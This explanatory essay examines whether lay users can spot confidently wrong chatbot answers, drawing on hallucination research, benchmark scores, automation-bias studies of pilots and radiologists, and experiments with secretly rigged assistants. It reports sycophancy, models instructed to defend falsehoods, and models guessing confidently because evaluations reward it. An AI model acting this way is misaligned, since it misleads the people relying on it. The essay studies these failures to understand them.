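# Whether people without expertise can resist wrong answers from AI chatbots

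## What it means to resist a wrong answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. They run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Some of their answers are false, and many of their users are lay users, who have no training or professional experience in the subject they are asking about. A confidently wrong answer, which is false but shows no sign of doubt, is hard for lay users to spot because they lack the knowledge they asked the chatbot for.

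Suppose a shop owner in the United States pays a freelance designer for a logo. The designer works from his own studio, has other clients and sends her an invoice, and they sign nothing. She asks a chatbot who owns the copyright. It replies that she does, because paid work is "work made for hire" and the law treats whoever commissioned such a work as its author.

In fact the designer owns the copyright. Under section 201(a) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, copyright belongs at first to the author, ordinarily the person who made the work. The reply was right that works made for hire are an exception. Under section 201(b), printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, the employer or commissioning party counts as the author of those works. The reply's mistake concerns the definition of the term in section 101, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, a 2021 circular for the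 general public, explains. A work qualifies only if an employee made it as part of the job, or if someone specially commissioned it for one of nine listed uses and both parties signed a written agreement that it would be a work made for hire. The nine uses are a contribution to a collective work, part of a film or other audiovisual work, a translation, a supplementary work such as a foreword, a compilation, an instructional text, a test, answer material for a test, and an atlas.

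The circular turns this into a seven-question questionnaire. One question is whether an employee created the work. The word "freelancer" does not settle that by itself, since courts look at such things as who supplied the workspace and tools, whether the hiring party withheld taxes, and whether the creator runs his own business. On the facts here, the creator was not an employee. Another question is whether there is a written agreement. There is none, so the questionnaire ends there and the logo is not a work made for hire. Even if the two of them had signed such an agreement, the logo would have failed the last question, because a shop's logo is not among the nine things on the list.

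She could instead have acquired the copyright by transfer, but under section 204(a) a transfer is valid only if the designer, who owns the rights, signs a written record of it. Under section 202, having the logo on her sign or hard drive gives her no rights in it either. The chatbot's answer rests entirely on her payment, which may well have bought her permission to use the logo but not the copyright. She may find this out when she tries to sell the business with the logo included.

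She could not have detected the error from the reply alone. The legal term is real, and so is the consequence the chatbot attached to it, but the reply omits two conditions, and someone who didn't know about them wouldn't notice they were missing. A correct reply ("the designer does, because you have no signed transfer") would have had the same grammar and assured tone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent, often confident language as fact, which makes the errors hard to detect.

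### Why models produce confident errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The group, most of whom work at OpenAI, traces them to both stages of building a model.

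In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this stage creates pressure towards falsehood even when every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof turns the model into a judge of validity. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate text, so one can set a cut-off, label everything above it valid and everything below it false, and count the mistakes on a test made half of true texts and half of random plausible falsehoods. The rate of false output then has a floor:

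err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false texts among the plausible ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones and rarely misspells. A birthday that never occurs in the training text follows no pattern, and 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. In that case err_iiv is high and the two subtracted terms are small, so the model must make errors. In a simplified setting, the group derives a rule of thumb that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries cause few errors because they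 occur repeatedly in the training text.

A model could avoid all this by replying "I don't know". Developers train models after pretraining partly to encourage that reply, but their scoring works against it. Most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

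Developers also tune models on the judgments of people who compare answers. This adds to the pressure because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, these raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. An answer can therefore sound confident even when the model is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but these signals help the shop owner only if the answer she reads mentions the uncertainty.

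Researchers disagree about whether language models will always hallucinate. The same 2026 work describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Much of the disagreement is over definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model's output and the truth as a hallucination, so they would count it even when a model always replied "I don't know". OpenAI would not, though such a model would be useless. OpenAI's definition is more relevant to a lay user, since an admission of ignorance does not mislead her.

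The logo answer probably has a different cause from the invented birthday. The rule on works made for hire is not a rare fact, but the popular half-true version of it ("if you paid for it, it's yours") must also be common in what people write. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when trained on real text, which contains mistakes and half-truths, than when trained on the idealized text in their proofs. Many current models may well get this question right, so the example stands for whichever question a given model gets wrong.

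### How often current models err

The scores published in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can be used to calculate how four leading models of late 2025 did on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The questions are hard trivia, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The last column gives the share of wrong answers when, as a simple precaution, the model answers each question twice and declines if it finds that its answers disagree.

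| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, with the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

The precaution also led to fewer correct answers (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71 to 61 percent right), so a developer whose goal is accuracy has little reason to adopt it. The group also tested a version whose instructions announced a penalty for errors. With a penalty of three or nine points per wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

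Newer models know more but still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals, so a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 follows at 43, with 67 percent of its answers correct. The difference between 67 and 43 implies that about 24 percent were wrong and that the model declined at most 9 percent. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer far more often than it declined.

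Both tests use difficult questions because easy ones would no longer distinguish between the models. The error rate on everyday questions must be lower and will vary by subject, so these percentages don't give the chance that the shop owner's answer is false. They are better evidence of how models perform near the limit of what they can answer correctly, and a lay user cannot tell which questions are near that limit.

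A falling error rate helps less than one might expect. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and AI company co-founder, calls the systems "plausibility engines" and takes little comfort from the decline in hallucinations. Obvious errors are the easy ones to catch, and people may stop checking a source that is nearly always right. The claim that people may stop checking is a conjecture, but it has some support from studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

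### Rejecting, suspending judgment, checking

The shop owner could resist by concluding that the answer is false. She would need a reason to do so, and the reply contains none. She could reject it out of a general distrust of chatbots and happen to be right, but the same distrust would have led her to reject the correct answer too.

She might instead suspend judgment and accept that she does not know who owns the logo. This is much easier than finding a fault in the answer, because she only has to recognize that she can't tell whether there is one. She can still act by asking the designer to sign a short transfer of the copyright. If she didn't already own it, she now has the signed transfer that section 204(a) requires, and if she did, the document was unnecessary but harmless.

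She can instead check the answer before she acts on it. Researchers use "verification" to mean testing an answer against something other than the model's own claims. Here that is quick once she has the Copyright Office's circular, because two truthful answers take her to the end of the questionnaire. Other subjects have no such circular, or have one that only a specialist can apply. Every check also takes time, including the many that find the answer was right.

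An experiment that only lets participants agree or disagree forces those who would have suspended judgment to pick a side, and one that forbids outside sources prevents participants from checking the answer. Such experiments measure how well people judge an answer just by reading it, which is only one part of resistance.

Whether anyone meant to mislead also matters. Nobody designed the logo answer to deceive the shop owner, but in some experiments researchers instruct a model to argue for a falsehood, and a fraudster could do the same outside the laboratory. The two kinds of answer may look identical on the screen, and both count as confidently wrong, but they differ in what happens when the user challenges them. A guess tends to change when the user repeats the question, as the three birthdays did, whereas a model instructed to defend one false claim can keep to it and fit its arguments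 to each objection. (A popular misconception that the model has absorbed from its training text may not change either.) Results from experiments on deliberate persuasion therefore do not carry over directly to ordinary mistakes.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy, falls between the two. Nobody intends the falsehood, but training on human preferences favors answers that users want to hear, such as telling the shop owner that the logo is hers.

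### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing over a task that one should do oneself, but experimenters can tally only the narrower sense answer by answer. Both are behaviors rather than feelings, so a person may distrust a chatbot and still follow it because checking would take an hour. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. A shop owner who dismissed a correct warning about the missing transfer would be no better off than one who believed the false reassurance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

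Two rates capture most of this. P(accept | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that a person accepts, and it measures overreliance. P(accept | right) is the share of right answers that she accepts; whatever it lacks of 100 percent is underreliance. To find out how well she tells the two kinds of answer apart, which researchers call discrimination, one needs both, and signal detection theory combines them in a single index:

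d' = z(P(accept | right)) − z(P(accept | wrong))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes roughly 1. The calculation assumes that each answer seems more or less plausible to the user. The plausibility of right answers follows one bell curve, that of wrong answers follows another of the same width, and the user accepts any answer above her own cut-off. The index d' is the distance between the centers of the two curves. If she becomes more suspicious in general, her cut-off rises and she accepts fewer answers of both kinds, but the curves don't move, so d' stays the same.

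The invented users in the table each receive 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. "Good decisions" is the number of right answers they accept plus wrong ones they reject. In the last column, users gain one point for each right answer they accept, lose nine for each wrong one they accept, and get zero for each rejection.

| Invented user | P(accept given right) | P(accept given wrong) | d' | Good decisions | Score if a wrong acceptance costs nine |
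|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | none | 80 | −100 |
| Trusting | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | 76 | −72 |
| Wary | 60% | 43% | 0.43 | 59 | −29 |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 88 | 36 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | none | 20 | 0 |

The wary user accepts barely half as many wrong answers as the trusting one, so a study that reported only P(accept | wrong) would make her look much better at resisting them. But her d', which measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, is almost the same. She has moved her cut-off for accepting any answer, and as a result she also rejects 40 percent of the right ones.

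The user who rejects every answer is the extreme case. Her overreliance is zero, the best possible score, but she has no discrimination because she treats right and wrong answers alike. (Her discrimination can't be calculated directly, because z has no finite value at 0 or 100 percent, but someone who accepted 1 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones would score −2.33 minus −2.33, which is 0.) Any warning that merely frightens people away from a chatbot will push them towards this row of the table.

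The top row shows that, with a model that is right 80 percent of the time, a person who accepts every answer makes more good decisions than the trusting user, who tries to judge the answers and does it badly. Weak judgment can be worse than none, so a lay user who accepts the chatbot's answers on minor matters is not being foolish.

Users should be surer of an answer before accepting it when a mistake would do more harm. If accepting a wrong answer does L times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance that the answer is right exceeds L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues derive this threshold for when a model should abstain rather than guess, but the same arithmetic applies to the person reading the answer. At L = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, and at L = 9 it is 90 percent. For a shop owner about to sell her business with the logo included,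 L may be higher than 9. The effect appears in the last column of the table, where only the discerning user ends above zero and the user who accepts nothing comes second.

To apply that threshold, a person has to know how likely the answer is to be right. This requires calibration, which means that her confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration is different from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who feels 80 percent sure of every answer from a model that is right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are wrong. At L = 9, where the threshold is 90 percent, she would still rightly stop and check. If the chatbot's fluent manner leaves her feeling 95 percent sure instead,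 she will act on every answer without checking, including the wrong one that leads her to sell a copyright belonging to the designer.

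## Automation bias in trained operators and experts

A copyright lawyer would probably have spotted the mistake about the logo at once. Knowledge does help people resist confidently wrong answers, but less than one would expect. Psychologists were testing a version of the idea that knowledge prevents such errors long before chatbots existed, on pilots and on students playing pilots, and medical researchers later tested it on doctors.

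### Errors of omission and errors of commission

By the 1990s, flight computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults, and pilots spent more time monitoring the computers. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied the term "automation bias" to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

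The shop owner who accepts the chatbot's wrong answer about her logo makes an error of commission. If she had instead asked for a list of everything to settle before selling the business, and the list had left out the copyright, she would make an error of omission by not thinking of it herself.

Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and indicated what to do.

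The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers had told the students who used the aid that it could make mistakes, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
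|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, the students who had it missed 2.44 events out of six, compared with 0.18 for the students who had only the instruments. When it was wrong, they did what it indicated 3.92 times out of six. Only one of them avoided all six of these errors, and almost a quarter made every one. (The 6.0 for the unaided students follows by subtraction from the totals. Nothing prompted them to respond wrongly. On the unannounced events Skitka counted any response as a success, so the 5.8 is generous too.)

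Catching these errors took no expertise. The students learned the task in one short session and could tell whether the aid was right by glancing at the correct gauge. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. People seem able to hold a fairly low opinion of an aid and still follow it when they are busy steering.

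Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, and among those who believed it made them more accurate. Errors were less common among students who thought the aid had often given wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44 for errors of commission). Causation could run in either direction here, since students who kept checking the gauges would also have discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

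Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays". The last row of the table makes that warning harder to interpret. Judged by the total alone, the aid would be worth installing, since students who had it handled five more events in every hundred correctly. This was because the events on which the aid was right far outnumbered the rest.

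But their score of 89 is also almost exactly the aid's own, 88. They did about as well as someone who obeys the aid every time, although the perfectly accurate instruments on their screen showed every right answer and could have taken them close to 100. Their group averages give a value of about 1.2 on d', an index of how well they told right instructions from wrong ones, which is between the values for the invented trusting user (0.44) and the invented discerning one (2.12).

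In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group tested several remedies. Adding a co-pilot who shared responsibility for the monitoring made no difference, and neither did requiring students to verify every instruction or showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them did help. Students who heard the explanation made an average of 2.59 errors of commission out of six, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training.

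The explanation had no effect on errors of omission, probably because a forewarned person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to prompt suspicion when an event goes unannounced. The conditions missing from the reply about the logo were hard to notice for the same reason.

### Professional pilots

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little training. Mosier and colleagues set similar traps in simulated flights for professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only by grouping the pilots afterwards, so other differences between the pilots may explain it.

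The pilots also tended to remember evidence that had never been there. When they described how they had reached a decision, some mentioned cues they would have expected to see in such a situation. Expertise may even do harm here, because a pilot, unlike a student, knows what an engine fire should look like on the instruments and can supply the missing signs from memory, which makes the false alarm seem confirmed.

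Pilots' statements about what they would do are also a poor guide to their behavior. In one simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

Comparisons of pilots by experience have mixed results, which suggests that training does not consistently protect against automation bias. Pilots with about 440 flight hours detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups became complacent. Mosier's group has also found that experienced pilots are more prone to errors of omission.

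### Why people monitor a reliable aid less

The worry that people stop checking a source that is nearly always right is older than chatbots, and aviation researchers call this behavior complacency. Work by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in the early 1990s indicated that people watch an aid less closely when its reliability stays constant than when it varies, especially when they have other tasks. Practice did not remove the effect and may even cause it, because people who repeatedly check and find no errors learn to see checking as a waste of time.

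The lesson is partly true. Suppose the shop owner needs five minutes to check an answer. She spends 50 minutes checking for every error she finds if one answer in ten is wrong, and more than eight hours if one in a hundred is. When errors are rare enough, checking costs more than the errors would.

People can check a more accurate aid less carefully and still make fewer errors overall. In a hypothetical example, an aid is wrong 20 percent of the time and its users miss 40 percent of its errors, so they act on a wrong answer in 8 percent of cases. If an improved version is wrong 2 percent of the time and users miss 90 percent of its errors, they act on a wrong answer in 1.8 percent of cases. Complacency is therefore not by itself an argument against better models. But users catch very few of the errors that remain, and some of those errors may affect important questions.

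A failure that people notice changes their behavior more than a long run of successes does. Their trust drops after the first such failure and recovers slowly. But they have to notice the failure, and an error in a paragraph about copyright is harder to notice than a stopped engine. A shop owner who relies on that paragraph may learn of the error years later, or never, and until then she counts the answer as another success.

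Looking at the evidence does not always prevent errors of commission. Experiments with automated aids suggest that people make these errors in several ways. Some never check the other instruments, or stop checking too soon. Some see the contradiction but decide that the aid must be right. Others look at the contradicting reading without taking it in. More knowledge of the subject would help most with wrongly deciding in favor of the aid, and least with failing to look.

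### Why people underuse advice

Research on advice seems at first to contradict all this, because its usual finding is that people take too little of it. In the standard experiment a person makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the shop owner guesses that replacing the logo on her signs and packaging would cost $4,000. A friend with a similar shop says $6,000, and she settles on $4,600. The weight is (4,600 − 4,000) / (6,000 − 4,000) = 0.3, so she has moved 30 percent of the way towards her friend's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

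If the two of them are equally good at such estimates and make their errors independently, she should move half way toward her friend's estimate, because their errors then partly cancel. If the true cost is $5,200, her guess was $1,200 too low and her friend's was $800 too high, but the midpoint is off by only $200. In experiments, people usually move between 30 and 40 percent of the way. They move further when the experimenter describes the adviser as an expert, but often still no more than half way.

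How much this costs depends on the adviser. When neither party leans consistently too high or too low, the best weight is

w = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of one's own errors and a that of the adviser's. For equals it is 0.5, and the combined estimate then has errors 71 percent as large as one's own. Someone who stops at 0.3 gets 76 percent, which is hardly worse. If the adviser's errors are half the size of one's own, the best weight is 0.8 and it brings the errors down to 45 percent. Stopping at 0.3 now leaves them at 72 percent. Stubbornness costs little with a peer and a great deal with an expert.

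Zonca, Giampino and colleagues measured such losses in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (*Communications Psychology*, 2026). Their 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged its direction and stated how sure they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Each participant worked with seven advisers that differed in accuracy, average confidence and how well their confidence tracked whether they were right. For comparison, a statistical model calculated the best possible final answer from the same information.

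Advice improved accuracy. In the first of the two experiments, it raised accuracy from 42 to 51 percent, and when adviser and participant were about equally accurate, the final answers were better than either would have managed alone. But participants gave the advice an average weight of only 0.36, while the advisers' average accuracy justified 0.5.

The largest loss came with the most accurate adviser, which was right about 20 percentage points more often than the participant. Participants gained 16 points from its advice but were still 6 points less accurate than the adviser, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The statistical model was 12 points more accurate than the participants.

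The usual explanation, that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's, cannot fully explain this habit, since someone guessing the direction of some dots has hardly any reasons to know. Ignorance of how good the advisers were cannot fully explain it either. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues disclosed the accuracy and confidence of both parties in advance, and the average weight was 0.35. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) likens the habit to conceding that an adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

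Participants also gave extra weight to advisers with higher average confidence, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. They discounted advisers who were always sure, but not enough. People would likewise give too much weight to a chatbot that sounds certain of everything.

People also differed widely in how well they used advice. The third who used it worst gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers, while the third who used it best gained 13 points on average. Participants did better if their confidence tracked their accuracy, even after Zonca and colleagues accounted for their skill at the task. Knowing when one is likely to be wrong seems to be a separate skill, useful to experts and lay users alike.

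### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

People treat advice from a machine somewhat differently from advice from a human, and studies have found differences in both directions. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the human alternative. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

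These findings are compatible. Appreciation describes people who have no particular reason to doubt the algorithm, and aversion describes people who have just watched it fail. Responses also depend on whether the task seems to call for empathy or moral judgment, and whether the alternative to the algorithm is a stranger's opinion or one's own. For the shop owner, the visible failure matters most, because algorithm aversion cannot protect her from an error she does not recognize. If she had seen a chatbot get things wrong, aversion might protect her from its later errors, but it would also make her reject its right answers.

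Timing may also explain much of why people in the advice experiments stuck to their own estimates while students in the flight simulator obeyed a faulty aid. The advice experiments require everyone to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. In the simulator, the aid announced an event while the students were steering and had not yet taken a reading, so they could follow its instruction instead of taking one themselves. This explanation is an inference, because the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, people can move partway toward an adviser's number, but pressing a button is all or nothing.

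A lay user is more like the students than the people who estimate and then revise, because she asks the chatbot when she has no answer of her own. In the formula for the best weight, her own errors s are very large and w is close to 1, so accepting nearly all of the advice is the right policy on average. But that policy leaves her with no resistance when the advice is wrong.

### Radiologists and physicians

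Medicine offers a cleaner test of expertise, because doctors with very different amounts of experience perform the same task. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

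| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Fall | Lowest possible d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points | 0.8 |

The last column is calculated from the group averages. It counts every wrong rating of a wrongly labeled mammogram as an acceptance of the suggestion. Some radiologists may have chosen a different wrong category, in which case their discrimination was better than the column shows.

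When the suggestions were right, beginners and veterans scored less than three points apart. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital with a good AI system could therefore go a long time without learning which of its radiologists can work well without it, and the radiologists themselves might not know either.

The very experienced readers resisted wrong labels far more often than the beginners did. They still rated more than half of the wrongly labeled mammograms incorrectly, although they could see each image and read mammograms professionally. Moderately experienced readers did only five percentage points better than beginners.

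How far this applies to ordinary practice is less certain. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and the researchers had deliberately built up trust beforehand. They also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so some of the fall reflects the loss of useful help rather than harm from bad suggestions. These limits don't easily explain the difference between the groups, because all worked under the same conditions.

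Studies of other kinds of diagnosis also found this bias, but at lower rates. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, describes research on automated readings of electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary drugs. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) cites a study of a computerized diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision and followed the computer's wrong advice in 6 percent of cases.

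These percentages cannot be compared with each other or with the mammogram results, because the tasks and the ways of counting differ. The 6 percent includes only clinicians who reached the right answer and then abandoned it, which plausibly happens less often than accepting a wrong answer before forming one's own.

Unlike a category on a scale, a language model's suggestion comes with an explanation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which physicians used a state-of-the-art language model for diagnosis and showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. One trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that the pattern seen with older aids also holds for chatbots and for people with medical training. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, confident prose worsens the bias,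 though none of the studies it covers tested this directly. An explanation could also reduce the bias in experts by giving them more statements to check for errors.

### What knowledge buys

To reject a wrong answer for a good reason, a person needs something independent to compare it with. She also has to make the comparison, and then she has to side with her own evidence against the aid. Written as probabilities, this is

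P(reject | wrong) = P(has an independent answer) × P(compares) × P(sides with it)

where each factor assumes that the step before it succeeded. The formula leaves out people who reject an answer by luck or from general distrust.

In the flight simulator, the students always had the correct information available, because the gauges were always right and always visible. They still rejected only 35 percent of the wrong instructions, so their errors came from failing to compare the instructions with the gauges or from siding with the instructions when the two disagreed. The very experienced radiologists rejected at least 46 percent of the wrong suggestions. The results don't show how many of their errors were on mammograms they would have misread anyway and how many occurred because a suggestion displaced a correct reading.

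Expertise mainly raises the first factor. The lawyer carries the definition of a work made for hire in her head, and the shop owner does not. Expertise should also raise the last one, because someone who can explain why an answer is wrong has better grounds for insisting on it. It does much less for the factor in the middle. Whether people compare at all depends on how busy they are, on how often their earlier checks turned up nothing, and on whether they formed a view before they saw the aid's. (Some interfaces require users to give their own answer first, a technique called cognitive forcing.)

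This leaves the lay user in a weaker position than the expert, but not a hopeless one. The first factor is zero for the shop owner only while she relies on what she already knows. Once she reads the Copyright Office's circular, she has an independent answer to this one question that is as good as the lawyer's. The lawyer may approve the chatbot's reply without using what she knows if she reads it at the end of a long day, before she has thought about the question herself.

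## How often people accept a chatbot's wrong answer

The flight simulator and mammogram experiments tested aids other than chatbots. To measure how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answer, researchers need to control when the chatbot is wrong. Several experiments from 2026 did this, either by giving the model secret instructions or by choosing questions it was bound to get wrong.

### Reasoning puzzles with a rigged assistant

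*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, reports three studies with a total of 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a similar puzzle, a shop sign and its bracket cost $110 together, and the sign costs $100 more than the bracket. How much does the bracket cost? Most people think of $10, but then the sign would cost $110 and the pair $120. The correct answer is $5, which makes the sign $105.

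In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. A third worked alone. The rest had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they were free to use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation either way.

People who had access to the assistant consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0 percent when it had the right answer and 31.5 percent when it had the wrong one, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

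Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny. But the share of people who followed wrong advice doesn't measure how much they scrutinized it. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed wrong advice would have given a wrong answer anyway, and some may have thought hard before following it.

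Accuracy is a better measure of the harm than agreement. Access to an assistant with the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and participants consulted it on 52.8 percent of those puzzles. Assuming the assistant had no effect when it wasn't consulted, each consultation lowered accuracy by an average of about 27 points (14.3/0.528). So roughly one consultation in four led to a wrong answer where the participant would otherwise have been right, far fewer than the four in five that ended in agreement. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points per consultation when the assistant was right.

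Participants followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Shaw and Nave do not report d', which measures this ability, but their follow rates imply a value of about 0.6. That is a little above the hypothetical trusting user's 0.44 and half of what the flight simulator students achieved with accurate gauges.

People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. One standard deviation more trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following them. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often. But a good reasoner is something like an expert on a reasoning puzzle, so this result is little evidence about whether intelligence would protect anyone from a false statement about copyright.

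People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the assistant was wrong, apparently because they consulted it less. Once they opened the chat, they were not reliably better than others at rejecting its wrong answers.

### When deferring pays

One might conclude that people should leave such an assistant alone, but the averages point the other way. Suppose it is right with probability p and people use it as they did in Study 1. Having it raises their accuracy if

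p × 71.0 + (1 − p) × 31.5 > 45.8

which holds once p exceeds 14.3/39.5, or about 36 percent. Shaw and Nave do not calculate this break-even point, but it follows from their three accuracy figures. It is so low because people had fewer right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. In the study itself the assistant was right about half the time, and people who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent for those working alone.

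If the model were right more than about 52 percent of the time, participants would have scored higher by copying every answer than by sometimes ignoring or overruling it, as they did. With a model that was right 90 percent of the time, people who copied every answer would score 90 percent, and people who behaved as these participants did would score 67 percent.

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants had reason to expect good advice, since the model would probably have solved most of these puzzles without the hidden instructions, which nobody told them about. Following a source that has usually been right is sensible, but an experimenter can make that policy fail by secretly rigging the source. On this view, much of the 79.8 percent reflects a good habit tested in an artificial setting.

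This is hard to fault as an account of average accuracy. It is less convincing as a defense of each decision to accept an answer, because checking the $10 answer takes one addition and skipping it saved only a few seconds.

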